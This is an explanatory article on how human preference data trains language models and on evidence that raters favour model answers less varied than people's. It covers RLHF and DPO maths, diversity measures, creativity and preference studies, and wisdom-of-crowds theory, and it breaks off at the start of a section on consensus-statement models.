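# When human raters prefer model answers that are less diverse than human answers

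## How raters' choices train a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Their developers then train them further on human judgements. Often, a person compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. These people are called raters (or annotators or labelers in some papers), and the records of their choices are called preference data.

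Raters often choose polished, conventional answers, yet people who answer the same questions themselves give a much wider range. There are four competing explanations: the common answer may be better, raters may reward what is familiar, combining many raters' votes may erase minority tastes, or raters may never have seen the alternatives. In each explanation, variety is lost at a particular point in the training process, so this section describes that process first.

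### One prompt, from sampling to training

The standard way to train a language model on raters' choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to the feedback, and optimising the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes preference training as largely about style and qualities that are hard to quantify. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers add a separate kind of reinforcement learning.

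Before raters compare answers, the model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. The fine-tuned model then generates the answers that raters compare. A frozen copy of it typically serves as the reference model, which is used in later training to measure how much the model has changed.

Developers sample several answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, and a rater ranks this candidate set. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later ones. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, on some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. For the prompt "What pet would suit a small flat?", two of four answers might recommend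 a cat, one fish and one a hamster. If the rater puts the friendlier of the two cat answers first, the ranking creates three records in which that answer beats another.

The rater in this example did not ask the question and may not live in a flat. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to infer what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, and acknowledged that this inference could differ from what the person actually intended. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly keep only which answer was "chosen" and which was "rejected". As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, so all of them may be good or all may be wrong.

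Models now do some of the rating. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more in 2026, while a judgement by a leading model costs less than a cent. The leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Next comes the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number in place of the next word. To fit it, developers need an assumption that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

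P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so equal scores give each answer an even chance. For each recorded pair, the training loss is −log P(chosen beats rejected), and training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss. If three raters in four prefer the cat answer to the fish answer, the odds are 3 to 1, and the best-fitting difference in scores is log 3, or about 1.1. Once trained, the reward model can also score answers that no rater has seen, such as one that recommends a budgie.

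The last step trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, but with a brake. Write p for the model in training, p₀ for the reference model, x for the prompt and y for an answer. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The first term is the expected reward of the model's own answers, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) over answers drawn from p. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A language model that moves far from p₀ produces text on which the reward model may no longer be accurate, and without the penalty the language model could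 collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over the model's own answers, so they combine into one average, of r − β log(p/p₀). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(p / (p₀ · exp(r/β))). The quantity p₀ · exp(r/β) does not sum to one over all possible answers, but dividing it by its total, Z(x), makes it a proper probability distribution. What remains is the KL divergence between p and that distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on p. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore

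p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The target probability of each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x), the sum used for rescaling, directly for a real model because it covers every possible text. Training therefore only approaches this target, by sampling answers and adjusting the model.

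Suppose the reference model recommends a cat 40% of the time, fish 30%, a hamster 20% and a budgie 10%. Suppose also that the cat answers score 1.1 and the others 0, which corresponds to three raters in four preferring the cat. With β = 1, the formula triples the cat's weight, and its share rises to 67%. With β = 0.5, the weight grows ninefold, because halving β squares that factor, and the share reaches 86%. The other three answers have equal scores, so they keep their relative proportions, at 7%, 5% and 2%. Always recommending a cat would earn more reward, but at β = 0.5 the extra KL penalty outweighs the gain. The objective is about 0.64 for that policy and 0.72 for the optimal one, which recommends a cat 86% of the time. An answer with zero probability under the reference model would stay at zero whatever its score.

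Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO rearranges the closed-form solution so that β · log(p/p₀) replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, then trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs.

### How researchers measure variety

Preference training can narrow the range of a model's answers. To check whether it has, researchers need a measure of diversity that they can compute for both people and models. They collect many answers to one prompt, from different people or from repeated runs of a model, and score the set. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on training models for both quality and diversity, computes its measures for each prompt and then averages them. If the answers to all prompts were pooled first, differences between the prompts would count as diversity in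 the answers.

Some measures of variety use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Averaging it over all pairs of answers gives the average pairwise similarity, which is high when the answers vary little. The result depends on the embedding model, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only using the same one.

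Entropy measures how answers are distributed across groups. It is the sum of −p · log p over the groups, where p is the fraction of answers in each group. It is zero when all answers agree and highest when they are spread evenly. Free text rarely repeats word for word, so computing entropy first requires deciding which answers belong together. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which is how many equally common answers would show the same variety. The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in *The Vendi Score* (2022), combines entropy with pairwise similarity. It takes the table of similarities between all pairs of answers, computes the table's eigenvalues, scales them to sum to one and takes the exponential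 of their entropy. A score of 5 means that the collection is as varied as five completely dissimilar answers.

Collision probability is the easiest measure to interpret. It is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and it equals the sum of each answer's squared share. Dividing 1 by this probability gives another effective number of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses collision probability to compare models with people.

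In the pets example, again with invented figures, 40% of the people who answer say a cat, 30% fish, 20% a hamster and 10% a budgie. Their collision probability is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, or about 3.3 effective answers. After training, the model's answers are a cat 85% of the time, fish 10% and a hamster 5%. Its collision probability is 0.7225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.735, or about 1.4 effective answers. Two of the model's answers therefore match about 2.5 times as often as two people's answers do (0.735 / 0.30).

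| Measure | People (40/30/20/10) | Model (85/10/5) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision probability | 0.30 | 0.735 |
| Effective answers, from collision | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| Effective answers, from entropy | 3.6 | 1.7 |

Skobelev and colleagues call this quotient the collision ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers are as varied as people's. They call any ratio above 1 "mode collapse", after the mode, the most frequent answer in a distribution. Other authors use the term only when a model concentrates on a few answers even though many good ones exist. That is a stronger claim, because the ratio doesn't measure whether the missing answers were good.

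The measures differ in how much weight they give to rare answers. The budgie contributes 0.01 of the 0.30 in the people's collision probability, about 3%, but 18% of their entropy. A model could lose every unusual answer and still appear diverse if judged by collision probability alone. Collision probability also depends on what counts as a match. Two replies that recommend a cat in different words collide if any recommendation of a cat counts, but not if the wording must be identical. Skobelev and colleagues replace the yes-or-no match with a similarity between 0 and 1. If this is the similarity between the replies' embeddings, collision probability becomes an average pairwise similarity.

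### Three kinds of variety

Variety among human answers is how much the replies differ when a hundred people each answer the question about pets, and variety among model answers is how much they differ when one model answers it a hundred times. Disagreement among raters is separate from both. It measures how often raters split over which of the same two answers is better, and researchers usually express it as an agreement rate. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters who produced the training data agreed about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose between two options by coin toss.

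How much human answers vary, how much raters agree and how much a model repeats itself do not determine one another. Human answers can vary while raters agree. For example, raters who would have suggested four different pets may all prefer a careful answer about cats to a curt one about budgies, even if one of them keeps budgies. Raters might also all have suggested a cat, yet split evenly between a brisk cat answer and a chatty one. The model may repeat itself in either case.

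Preference data records which answers raters chose and, through the answers they chose from, a small sample of the model's range. It doesn't include what the raters would have written themselves, so anyone who wants to compare a model's range of answers with people's must collect human answers separately.

Training preserves only part of the disagreement among raters. In a simple formal framework that Casper and colleagues set out, and which they warn does not match reality in several ways, feedback comes from one person with consistent desires, plus random noise. The Bradley–Terry model also cannot distinguish lasting disagreement between raters from inconsistency within each rater. A score gap of 1.1 fits equally well whether three quarters of the raters always prefer the cat answer and one quarter never does, or every rater picks it three times in four. Telling these cases apart would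 require records of which rater made each choice, with repeated judgements from the same people.

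## Cases where raters prefer model answers that vary less than people's

All four explanations start from the observation that raters favour model answers that vary less than people's. Confirming this requires measuring both how often raters choose a model's answer over a person's and how much the answers vary within each group. Most researchers measure only one. Combining one team's preference result with another's variety result is risky because the models, prompts and raters usually differ.

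### Answers to everyday questions

The preference shows up clearly on question-and-answer websites. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected real answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and had language models answer the same questions. One hundred university students then saw a real answer and an AI answer side by side, in random order and without labels. They chose which looked more like a real user's answer and which they would rather like or endorse.

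All 100 students judged all 134 pairs, and the researchers counted the majority's choice for each pair. The majority found the AI answer less human-like in 125 of the pairs (93.3%) but preferred it in 81 (60.4%, 95% confidence interval 52.0% to 68.3%). Combined with the rate at which the choices on human-likeness and preference differed, these figures imply that in 74 pairs the majority preferred the AI answer even though it judged the human answer more human-like.

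The students answered both questions on the same page. Zhang and colleagues caution that this may have primed them, since deciding which answer a machine wrote may change how a rater judges its quality. The researchers also edited some AI answers to remove excessive explanation. Raters preferred the edited answers in 67.4% of judgements and judged them more human-like in 31.1%, but the gain in preference from editing is within the margin of error.

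The experiment doesn't show that the AI answers varied less. Zhang and colleagues scored every answer for logic, emotion and expression, then measured how far the AI answers' scores were from the human answers' scores. Two sets of scores can be far apart and still have the same spread. For example, if every AI answer scored exactly two points higher on logic than its human counterpart, the distance would be large even though the AI scores varied as much as the human ones.

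### Ideas and stories

*Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI* (Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive, 2024) measured both preference and variety on the same creative texts, though with chatbots from 2023. The experiment gave people, GPT-4 and Google's Bard a choice between describing a future society and describing something they would invent if they only had to think of it. More than 3,000 raters scored the texts for creativity from 0 to 10. To count distinct ideas, the researchers computed an embedding of each text and grouped texts with similar meanings.

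| Source | Creativity rating, relative to people | Distinct ideas, all texts | Distinct ideas, 100 best-rated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1.9 | 28% of 224 | 36 |
| People without AI | 0 | 30% of 688 | 52 |
| Bard | −0.9 | 13% of 216 | 17 |

Raters clearly preferred GPT-4's texts. About 43% of them reached the top tenth of all ratings, compared with 4% of the texts that people wrote alone. The comparison across all texts, in which GPT-4 looks almost as varied as people, overstates its relative variety. People wrote three times as many texts, and the share of distinct ideas tends to fall as a collection grows because later texts increasingly repeat earlier ones. The researchers also asked each chatbot for four alternative answers at a time, which encourages variety. The last column compares equal numbers of texts, where people had 52 distinct ideas and GPT-4 had 36. Bohren and colleagues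 acknowledge that their threshold for calling two ideas the same is somewhat arbitrary. With a looser threshold, people had 10 distinct ideas and GPT-4 had 7.

Bard's texts were the most repetitive and received the lowest ratings, so repetition alone does not lead to high ratings. Bohren and colleagues note that raters scored AI texts lower than human ones in an experiment by Charness and Grieco that used one of the same tasks. They attribute the different result to that experiment's older model, GPT-3.5, and to a prompt that did not ask for creativity.

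In an earlier study of writing with AI help, now mainly of historical interest, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one story idea from GPT-4, some up to five, and the rest worked alone. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had help. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which included a story's prospects of publication, by 9.0%. Writers who had scored high on a separate creativity test gained almost nothing.

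Both forms of help also made the stories more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured the cosine similarity between each story and the average of the others in its group, on a scale of 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small on that scale, but they equal roughly a tenth of the range among stories by unaided writers. The experiment shows that higher ratings and lower variety can occur together, but not how varied GPT-4's own stories would have been.

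AI ideas can also make people's ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025), 844 volunteers suggested unusual uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. Each volunteer first saw a few example ideas, and each new idea became an example for later volunteers. Ideas grew more alike over time in groups that saw only human examples. They became more varied in groups that saw many ChatGPT examples than in the human-only groups, whether or not the AI examples were labeled. Seeing only a few AI examples had little or no effect.

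Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas interrupted people's tendency to copy one another. Their volunteers also only saw AI ideas mixed in with human ones, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers requested an idea and built a story on it. The result is evidence against any general claim that AI narrows people's ideas. Originality did not change, but the researchers scored it with a trained classifier rather than raters, so the study does not show whether raters would have preferred the more varied set.

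#### Stories written entirely by models

The best evidence on variety in stories that models write alone comes from *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026). The researchers took 44 writing prompts from a Reddit forum, along with short human stories that had at least 100 upvotes, and had ten models write from the same prompts. Raters then read a reference story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot. When a model had written the reference, and the other two stories were by a human and a different model, raters picked the model's story 91% of the time.

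Leading models also wrote stories that resembled each human story more than the human stories resembled one another. In a larger set of comparisons, Thennal D K and Hatzel used GPT-5 to judge whether a second human story or a model's story was closer to a reference human story. When the model was Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 chose the second human story in only 6.8% of the judgements it was most confident about. The figure was 50% for three small models.

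This happens when a model writes the average story. Suppose that human stories scatter independently around an average, with a mean squared distance of σ² from it. The mean squared distance between two human stories is then 2σ², while a story exactly at the average has a mean squared distance of only σ² from human stories. Average stories are therefore relatively close to people's stories, but a hundred of them contain almost no variety. Asking the models to write something as different as possible from all previous stories barely increased the variety.

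Thennal D K and Hatzel did not ask which stories people liked, but Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller did, using different stories, in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026). They paired ten winning entries from a flash fiction competition with GPT-4o stories on the same premises. Raters found the AI stories more kitschy, even when they liked them better and did not know who had written them. In contrast, a 2025 experiment described in the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) found that people considered human story endings more surprising and preferred them. For stories, the evidence that models vary less than people is stronger than the evidence that raters prefer the models' stories.

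#### Jokes, poems and research ideas

The evidence on jokes comes from separate experiments on variety and preference. In 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90% of the replies were one of the same 25 jokes. A year later, Gorenz and Schwarz reported that raters found ChatGPT's jokes as funny as people's or funnier. But their study set specific tasks, such as inventing a funny meaning for an acronym, so the jokes that raters enjoyed were not the 25 that ChatGPT kept repeating. For poems, only the preference is established. Porter and Machery found in 2024 that non-expert readers rated AI poems above those of famous poets, but they did not measure how much the AI poems varied.

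One project on research ideas measured both how raters judged model answers and how much those answers varied. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language-technology researchers, some to write project ideas and others to review ideas without knowing their source. The reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas. But when the team had the model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. The team removed duplicates before the review, so the reviewers didn't see the repetition.

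### Why rating answers one at a time misses repetition

Reviewers would probably have missed much of the repetition even without that filter. As Bohren and colleagues point out, rating each text individually leaves out how varied a source is. The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Let w(y) be the probability that a model's answer y beats a randomly chosen human answer to the same prompt. If the model gives answer y with probability p(y), its overall win rate is

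W = Σ p(y) · w(y)

The model's expected win rate is an average over single answers, so it doesn't compare the model's answers with each other. If 100 near-identical answers each have a 60% chance of beating a human answer, the expected win rate is 60%, the same as for 100 completely different answers with the same individual chances. Collision probability, Σ p(y)², does compare the model's answers, because it is the probability that two independently sampled answers are the same.

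A win rate can even favour repetition. W is the average of w(y) over a model's answers, with no credit for variety, so a model maximises it by always giving the answer with the highest w(y). In the pets example from the previous section, suppose that an answer recommending a cat beats a random human answer 62% of the time, fish 58%, a hamster 55% and a budgie 50%. A model that recommends these pets in the same proportions as people do (40%, 30%, 20% and 10%) wins 58.2% of its comparisons, while a model that always recommends a cat wins 62%.

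Showing raters several answers at once solves only part of the problem. InstructGPT's raters could notice repetition among the answers they ranked, but a ranking can't record that most of the answers are the same.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang observed in 2019 that human evaluation captures the quality of generated text but not its diversity, and that a system could do well with raters by copying sentences from its training data. Statistical tests of how well a model predicts human text do detect missing variety, but they barely penalise a model that occasionally writes nonsense.

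Their proposed measure, HUSE, combines the two. For each text, it uses the raters' judgement of how typical the text is and the probability the model assigns to it. It measures how often the best possible classifier, given only these two numbers, would mistake human text for machine text or the reverse. A model that concentrates on a few good sentences gives them unusually high probabilities, so the classifier can identify them as machine text even when raters cannot. The method needs the model's probabilities, which companies often do not provide for their chatbots.

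### Who rates, and what they know about the source

The preference for AI text also depends on who the raters are. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same assignment. Twenty-eight trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

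The odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report for writing quality imply that the trained writers preferred the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. The general readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while the trained writers scored 0.41. The general readers' modest preference for AI is therefore an average of widely differing judgments, not a view most of them consistently shared.

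A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), examines the reasons raters gave. Lay raters mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, the inner life of characters, imagery and sentence construction. A developer who recruits the general public as raters will therefore collect different preference data than one who recruits novelists, even for the same answers.

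Experts do not object to all machine writing, however. Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate ChatGPT model on the complete works of each of 30 authors. With these models, the trained writers preferred the AI passage for quality 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. Detection software flagged 3% of the new AI passages, compared with 97% of the earlier ones. This suggests the experts had been rejecting the models' default style, including its clichés. The researchers did not measure variety in either condition, so they cannot say whether the fine-tuned models' passages differed from one another as much as the human ones did.

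Telling raters which answers came from AI also shifts their choices slightly toward human answers. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), 846 people chose between human and AI answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, and some of them saw labels identifying the source. The labels raised the odds of choosing the human answer by about 12%, but people still chose the AI answer most of the time. The precision of this estimate is doubtful because the analysis clustered its standard errors by gender, which leaves far too few groups to calculate them reliably. The AI answers were also longer on average, at 1,854 to 2,265 characters compared with 1,515 for the human ones, so the overall preference for them may partly reflect length.

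Bohren and colleagues tested whether suspecting AI authorship, without seeing labels, affects ratings. They told one group of raters that some texts might come from AI and asked them to guess which. The warning did not change average ratings. Raters did score texts they believed were AI's about 0.11 points lower out of 10, but that penalty is much smaller than GPT-4's lead of nearly two points. They also guessed poorly, correctly identifying 61% of GPT-4's texts and only 37% of Bard's. In most preference data for training, by contrast, every candidate comes from a model, so a general dislike of AI would affect all candidates alike.

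### How varied models are in 2026

*AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes a project that tested 27 models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, and found that every model gave less varied information than a Google search. The researchers asked about each topic in 200 different ways, based on real users' questions, and extracted about 70 million claims from the answers. The most varied model, OpenAI's GPT-5, was at least 18.7% less varied than the search results. Search results are a demanding standard for a single model because they collect the work of many authors. The researchers did not compare the models with individual people or ask which answers users preferred.

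Switching between models recovers only some of the missing variety. The German technology site heise, in *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*, described a Duke University experiment in which 22 models and more than 100 people took three standard creativity tests. Individual models scored slightly higher than individual people on two of the tests and lower on the third, but answers from different models were much more alike than answers from different people. The scores came from the tests themselves, so they do not show which answers raters would have preferred.

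A later preprint from Duke, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), suggests that different companies' models are becoming more alike. The researchers asked 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 to list unusual uses for ten everyday objects and answer 100 open-ended prompts from Infinity-Chat, a collection of real user queries. They then embedded the answers and calculated the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between answers from different companies' models released around the same time.

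On the task about everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the Infinity-Chat prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that companies with many models were not causing the trend, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period. The distance fell every time for both sets of prompts.

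This evidence supports the claim that different companies' models have become more alike, but not necessarily that each model's answers have become less varied. Patel and colleagues collected one answer per model to each prompt, so they could not measure how often a model repeats itself. They also embedded each list of uses as a single text, so models that had adopted a similar layout or length could seem to have more similar ideas. They had no human comparison group and did not separate the effects of preference training from those of shared training data or of models being trained on one another's outputs.

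*The One-Word Census* (2026), another survey of models, found a similar trend, with notable exceptions. It asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a language or a dance, and scored each model by surprisal, which is low when a model gives conventional answers. Across 58 models from six major developers, later releases tended to have lower surprisal, but the correlation was weak (−0.27).

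Anthropic's Claude models first followed this trend and then partly reversed it. Surprisal fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest of all the models, then rose to 1.67 for Opus 5, 1.76 for Fable 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5. DeepSeek's models also moved in both directions. One version of DeepSeek V3 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. Its successor, V3.2, did so in only 7, and offered Esperanto and Swahili when asked for a language. The next generation, V4, was more conventional again.

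The variety of a model's answers also depends on their format. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary chat with structured output, in which a model fills in a fixed format such as JSON so that other software can read its answer, and finds that structured answers vary less. Developers usually collect human preferences in chat, so raters see more varied answers than software gets when it requests structured recommendations from the same model.

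## The view that the common answer is usually the better answer

The simplest explanation for why raters prefer conventional answers is that those answers are usually better. If so, much of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes. For questions with a correct answer, researchers have more than a century of evidence that a crowd's combined answer is more accurate than most of its members' answers.

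### How errors cancel

In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) analysed a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Some competitors were butchers and farmers, while others had little knowledge to guide them. The median, or middle, of the 787 legible guesses was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the true weight of 1,198 pounds.

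In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) used Galton's working papers to correct small copying errors in these figures. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, and the median guess was 1,208. The mean guess equaled the ox's weight, even though the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds.

The diversity prediction theorem explains how such scattered guesses can have an accurate mean. Let g₁, …, gₙ be the guesses, m their mean and t the true value. Then

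(m − t)² = average of (gᵢ − t)² − average of (gᵢ − m)²

The left side is the crowd's squared error. The right side is the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance, which measures how spread out the guesses are.

The proof splits each person's error into two parts, gᵢ − t = (gᵢ − m) + (m − t). Squaring both sides gives

(gᵢ − t)² = (gᵢ − m)² + 2(gᵢ − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

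When we average over all the guesses, the middle term becomes zero because m − t is the same for every guess and the deviations gᵢ − m average to zero. So the average individual squared error equals the variance plus the crowd's squared error. Subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

Suppose three people guess 6, 10 and 17 when the true value is 12. Their mean is 11, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 36, 4 and 25, which average 21.67. The squared distances from the mean are 25, 1 and 36, which average 20.67. Subtracting this from 21.67 gives 1, the crowd's squared error.

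The crowd's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of its members, because a variance is never negative. But it can exceed the squared error of the best member. One of Galton's competitors guessed exactly 1,197 pounds, so even that crowd only tied with its best member.

*Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect on a much wider range of questions. About 1,700 people answered up to 1,000 questions in 50 subjects, from the populations of countries to the breeds of dogs. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most frequent choice for multiple-choice questions. On a typical question, it ranked at about the 66th percentile of individual answers for numerical questions and the 60th for multiple choice. Over all 20 questions in a subject, the crowd's rank rose to the 86th or 87th percentile, because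 few individuals did well on every question.

The multiple-choice result is more relevant to raters because it concerns the most common answer, not an average. The most common answer was correct 72% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a rater who knew nothing about a subject would do better to pick it than to guess.

### When errors do not cancel

The theorem is true of any set of guesses, however inaccurate. For the crowd to be accurate, the question must have an answer that is the same for everyone, and people's errors must not all be in the same direction. Adding 10 to each guess in the example makes them 16, 20 and 27. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, so the mean is now 21, nine above the true value. The variance is still 20.67, but the average individual squared error rises to 101.67 and the crowd's rises to 81.

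A crowd can also become misleading when its members see each other's answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) let people revise their estimates on factual questions after seeing others' answers. The estimates became more alike, but the crowd did not become more accurate, and the truth ended up nearer the edge of their range.

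Suppose the guesses of 6, 10 and 17 move to 10.5, 11 and 11.5. The mean is still 11, so the crowd's squared error is still 1. Each person is now closer to the truth, and the average individual squared error has fallen from 21.67 to 1.17. But the true value of 12 now lies outside the range of guesses, and anyone who sees how closely the guesses agree will be confident that 12 is wrong.

Researchers disagree about how general this result is. The reply *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier experiments in which feedback about other people's estimates improved accuracy. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and concluded that the effect depends on both the initial estimates and the structure of the network connecting people.

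Simoiu and colleagues found that showing participants the most popular answers so far lowered the crowd's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 72% to 67%, while showing them the three most recent answers left it at 72%. Showing the popular answers did the most harm when the first few participants happened to be wrong, because later participants followed them and the crowd never recovered.

Agreement among language models is also weak evidence of accuracy. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, with matched groups of model agents in which each agent started from one participant's initial answer. In the main like-for-like comparisons, the model groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage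 points more often than the human groups, but their consensus did not track accuracy.

A rater faces a similar problem. The answers in a candidate set often come from a single model, so their agreement is not independent evidence that they are right. If the model learned a mistake in training, every answer may repeat it, and combining the answers removes only the errors that differ between them.

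*Probing LLM World Models* by Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) illustrates this with ten models from 2023 and 2024, each asked 30 times to estimate quantities such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup. For Llama 2 70B, the most frequent estimate was off by 140% of the true value on average, and the median by 49%. For GPT-4, the median was barely better than the most frequent estimate (100% compared with 107%), which suggests that most of its estimates were wrong in the same direction. People did better than GPT-4, with errors of 57% for the median and 61% for the most frequent answer. For numerical estimates, then, the median is safer than the most common answer.

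### When one answer has to serve everyone

Many prompts have no single correct answer, but even then there is an argument for giving the most common one. Suppose that 60% of the users who send a prompt want answer A and 40% want answer B, and that the model can't tell which users are which. A model that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. A model that samples in proportion, giving A 60% of the time and B 40%, satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If the model gives A with probability q, the share of satisfied users is

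0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when q = 1. With more than two answers, the satisfied share is an average over the model's answers, like a win rate, so always giving the most popular answer still maximises it. If the people in the pets example each want the pet they would recommend, always suggesting a cat satisfies 40% of them. Matching the human proportions satisfies 30%, which is the collision probability of the human answers.

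A rater who must choose one best answer is therefore right to pick the most popular answer, even against their own taste. If every rater judges on the user's behalf, as InstructGPT's raters had to, and knows which answer is more popular, they will all choose A. The preference data then won't show that 40% of users want B.

Always giving A raises the average but never satisfies the 40% of users who want B, whereas proportional sampling would give them B 40% of the time. The calculation also assumes that each user asks only once. If users can ask a second time, a model that always gives A still satisfies only 60% of them. With proportional sampling, 84% of the users who want A and 64% of those who want B see their preferred answer at least once, or 76% overall.

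Asking users what they want, or offering both answers, could satisfy everyone. Some users will dislike the extra question or the longer reply, but offering both is better than always giving A if more than 60% of users are happy to get both.

Popularity also doesn't measure how much an answer matters to the people who want it. If getting the right answer matters more than one and a half times as much to a user who wants B as to one who wants A, B is the better single answer.

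It is unclear how closely raters' choices follow majority opinion. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) studied everyday beliefs using the judgements of 2,046 people. These people disagreed even about simple statements, and nearly half rejected the saying that 80% of success is showing up. The researchers scored models on how well they matched and predicted the majority's judgements. They compared these scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where users choose between two models' answers.

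Across the 24 models with ratings, the correlation was 0.22, too weak to distinguish from zero. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.21 and 0.57. The result doesn't support the idea that users prefer models with majority views, but it can't rule the idea out.

### Models trained to write consensus statements

For some tasks, agreement is the goal. A group that has to act together needs a statement its members can accept, even if the alternatives are more original. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that researchers at Google DeepMind trained to write such statements.

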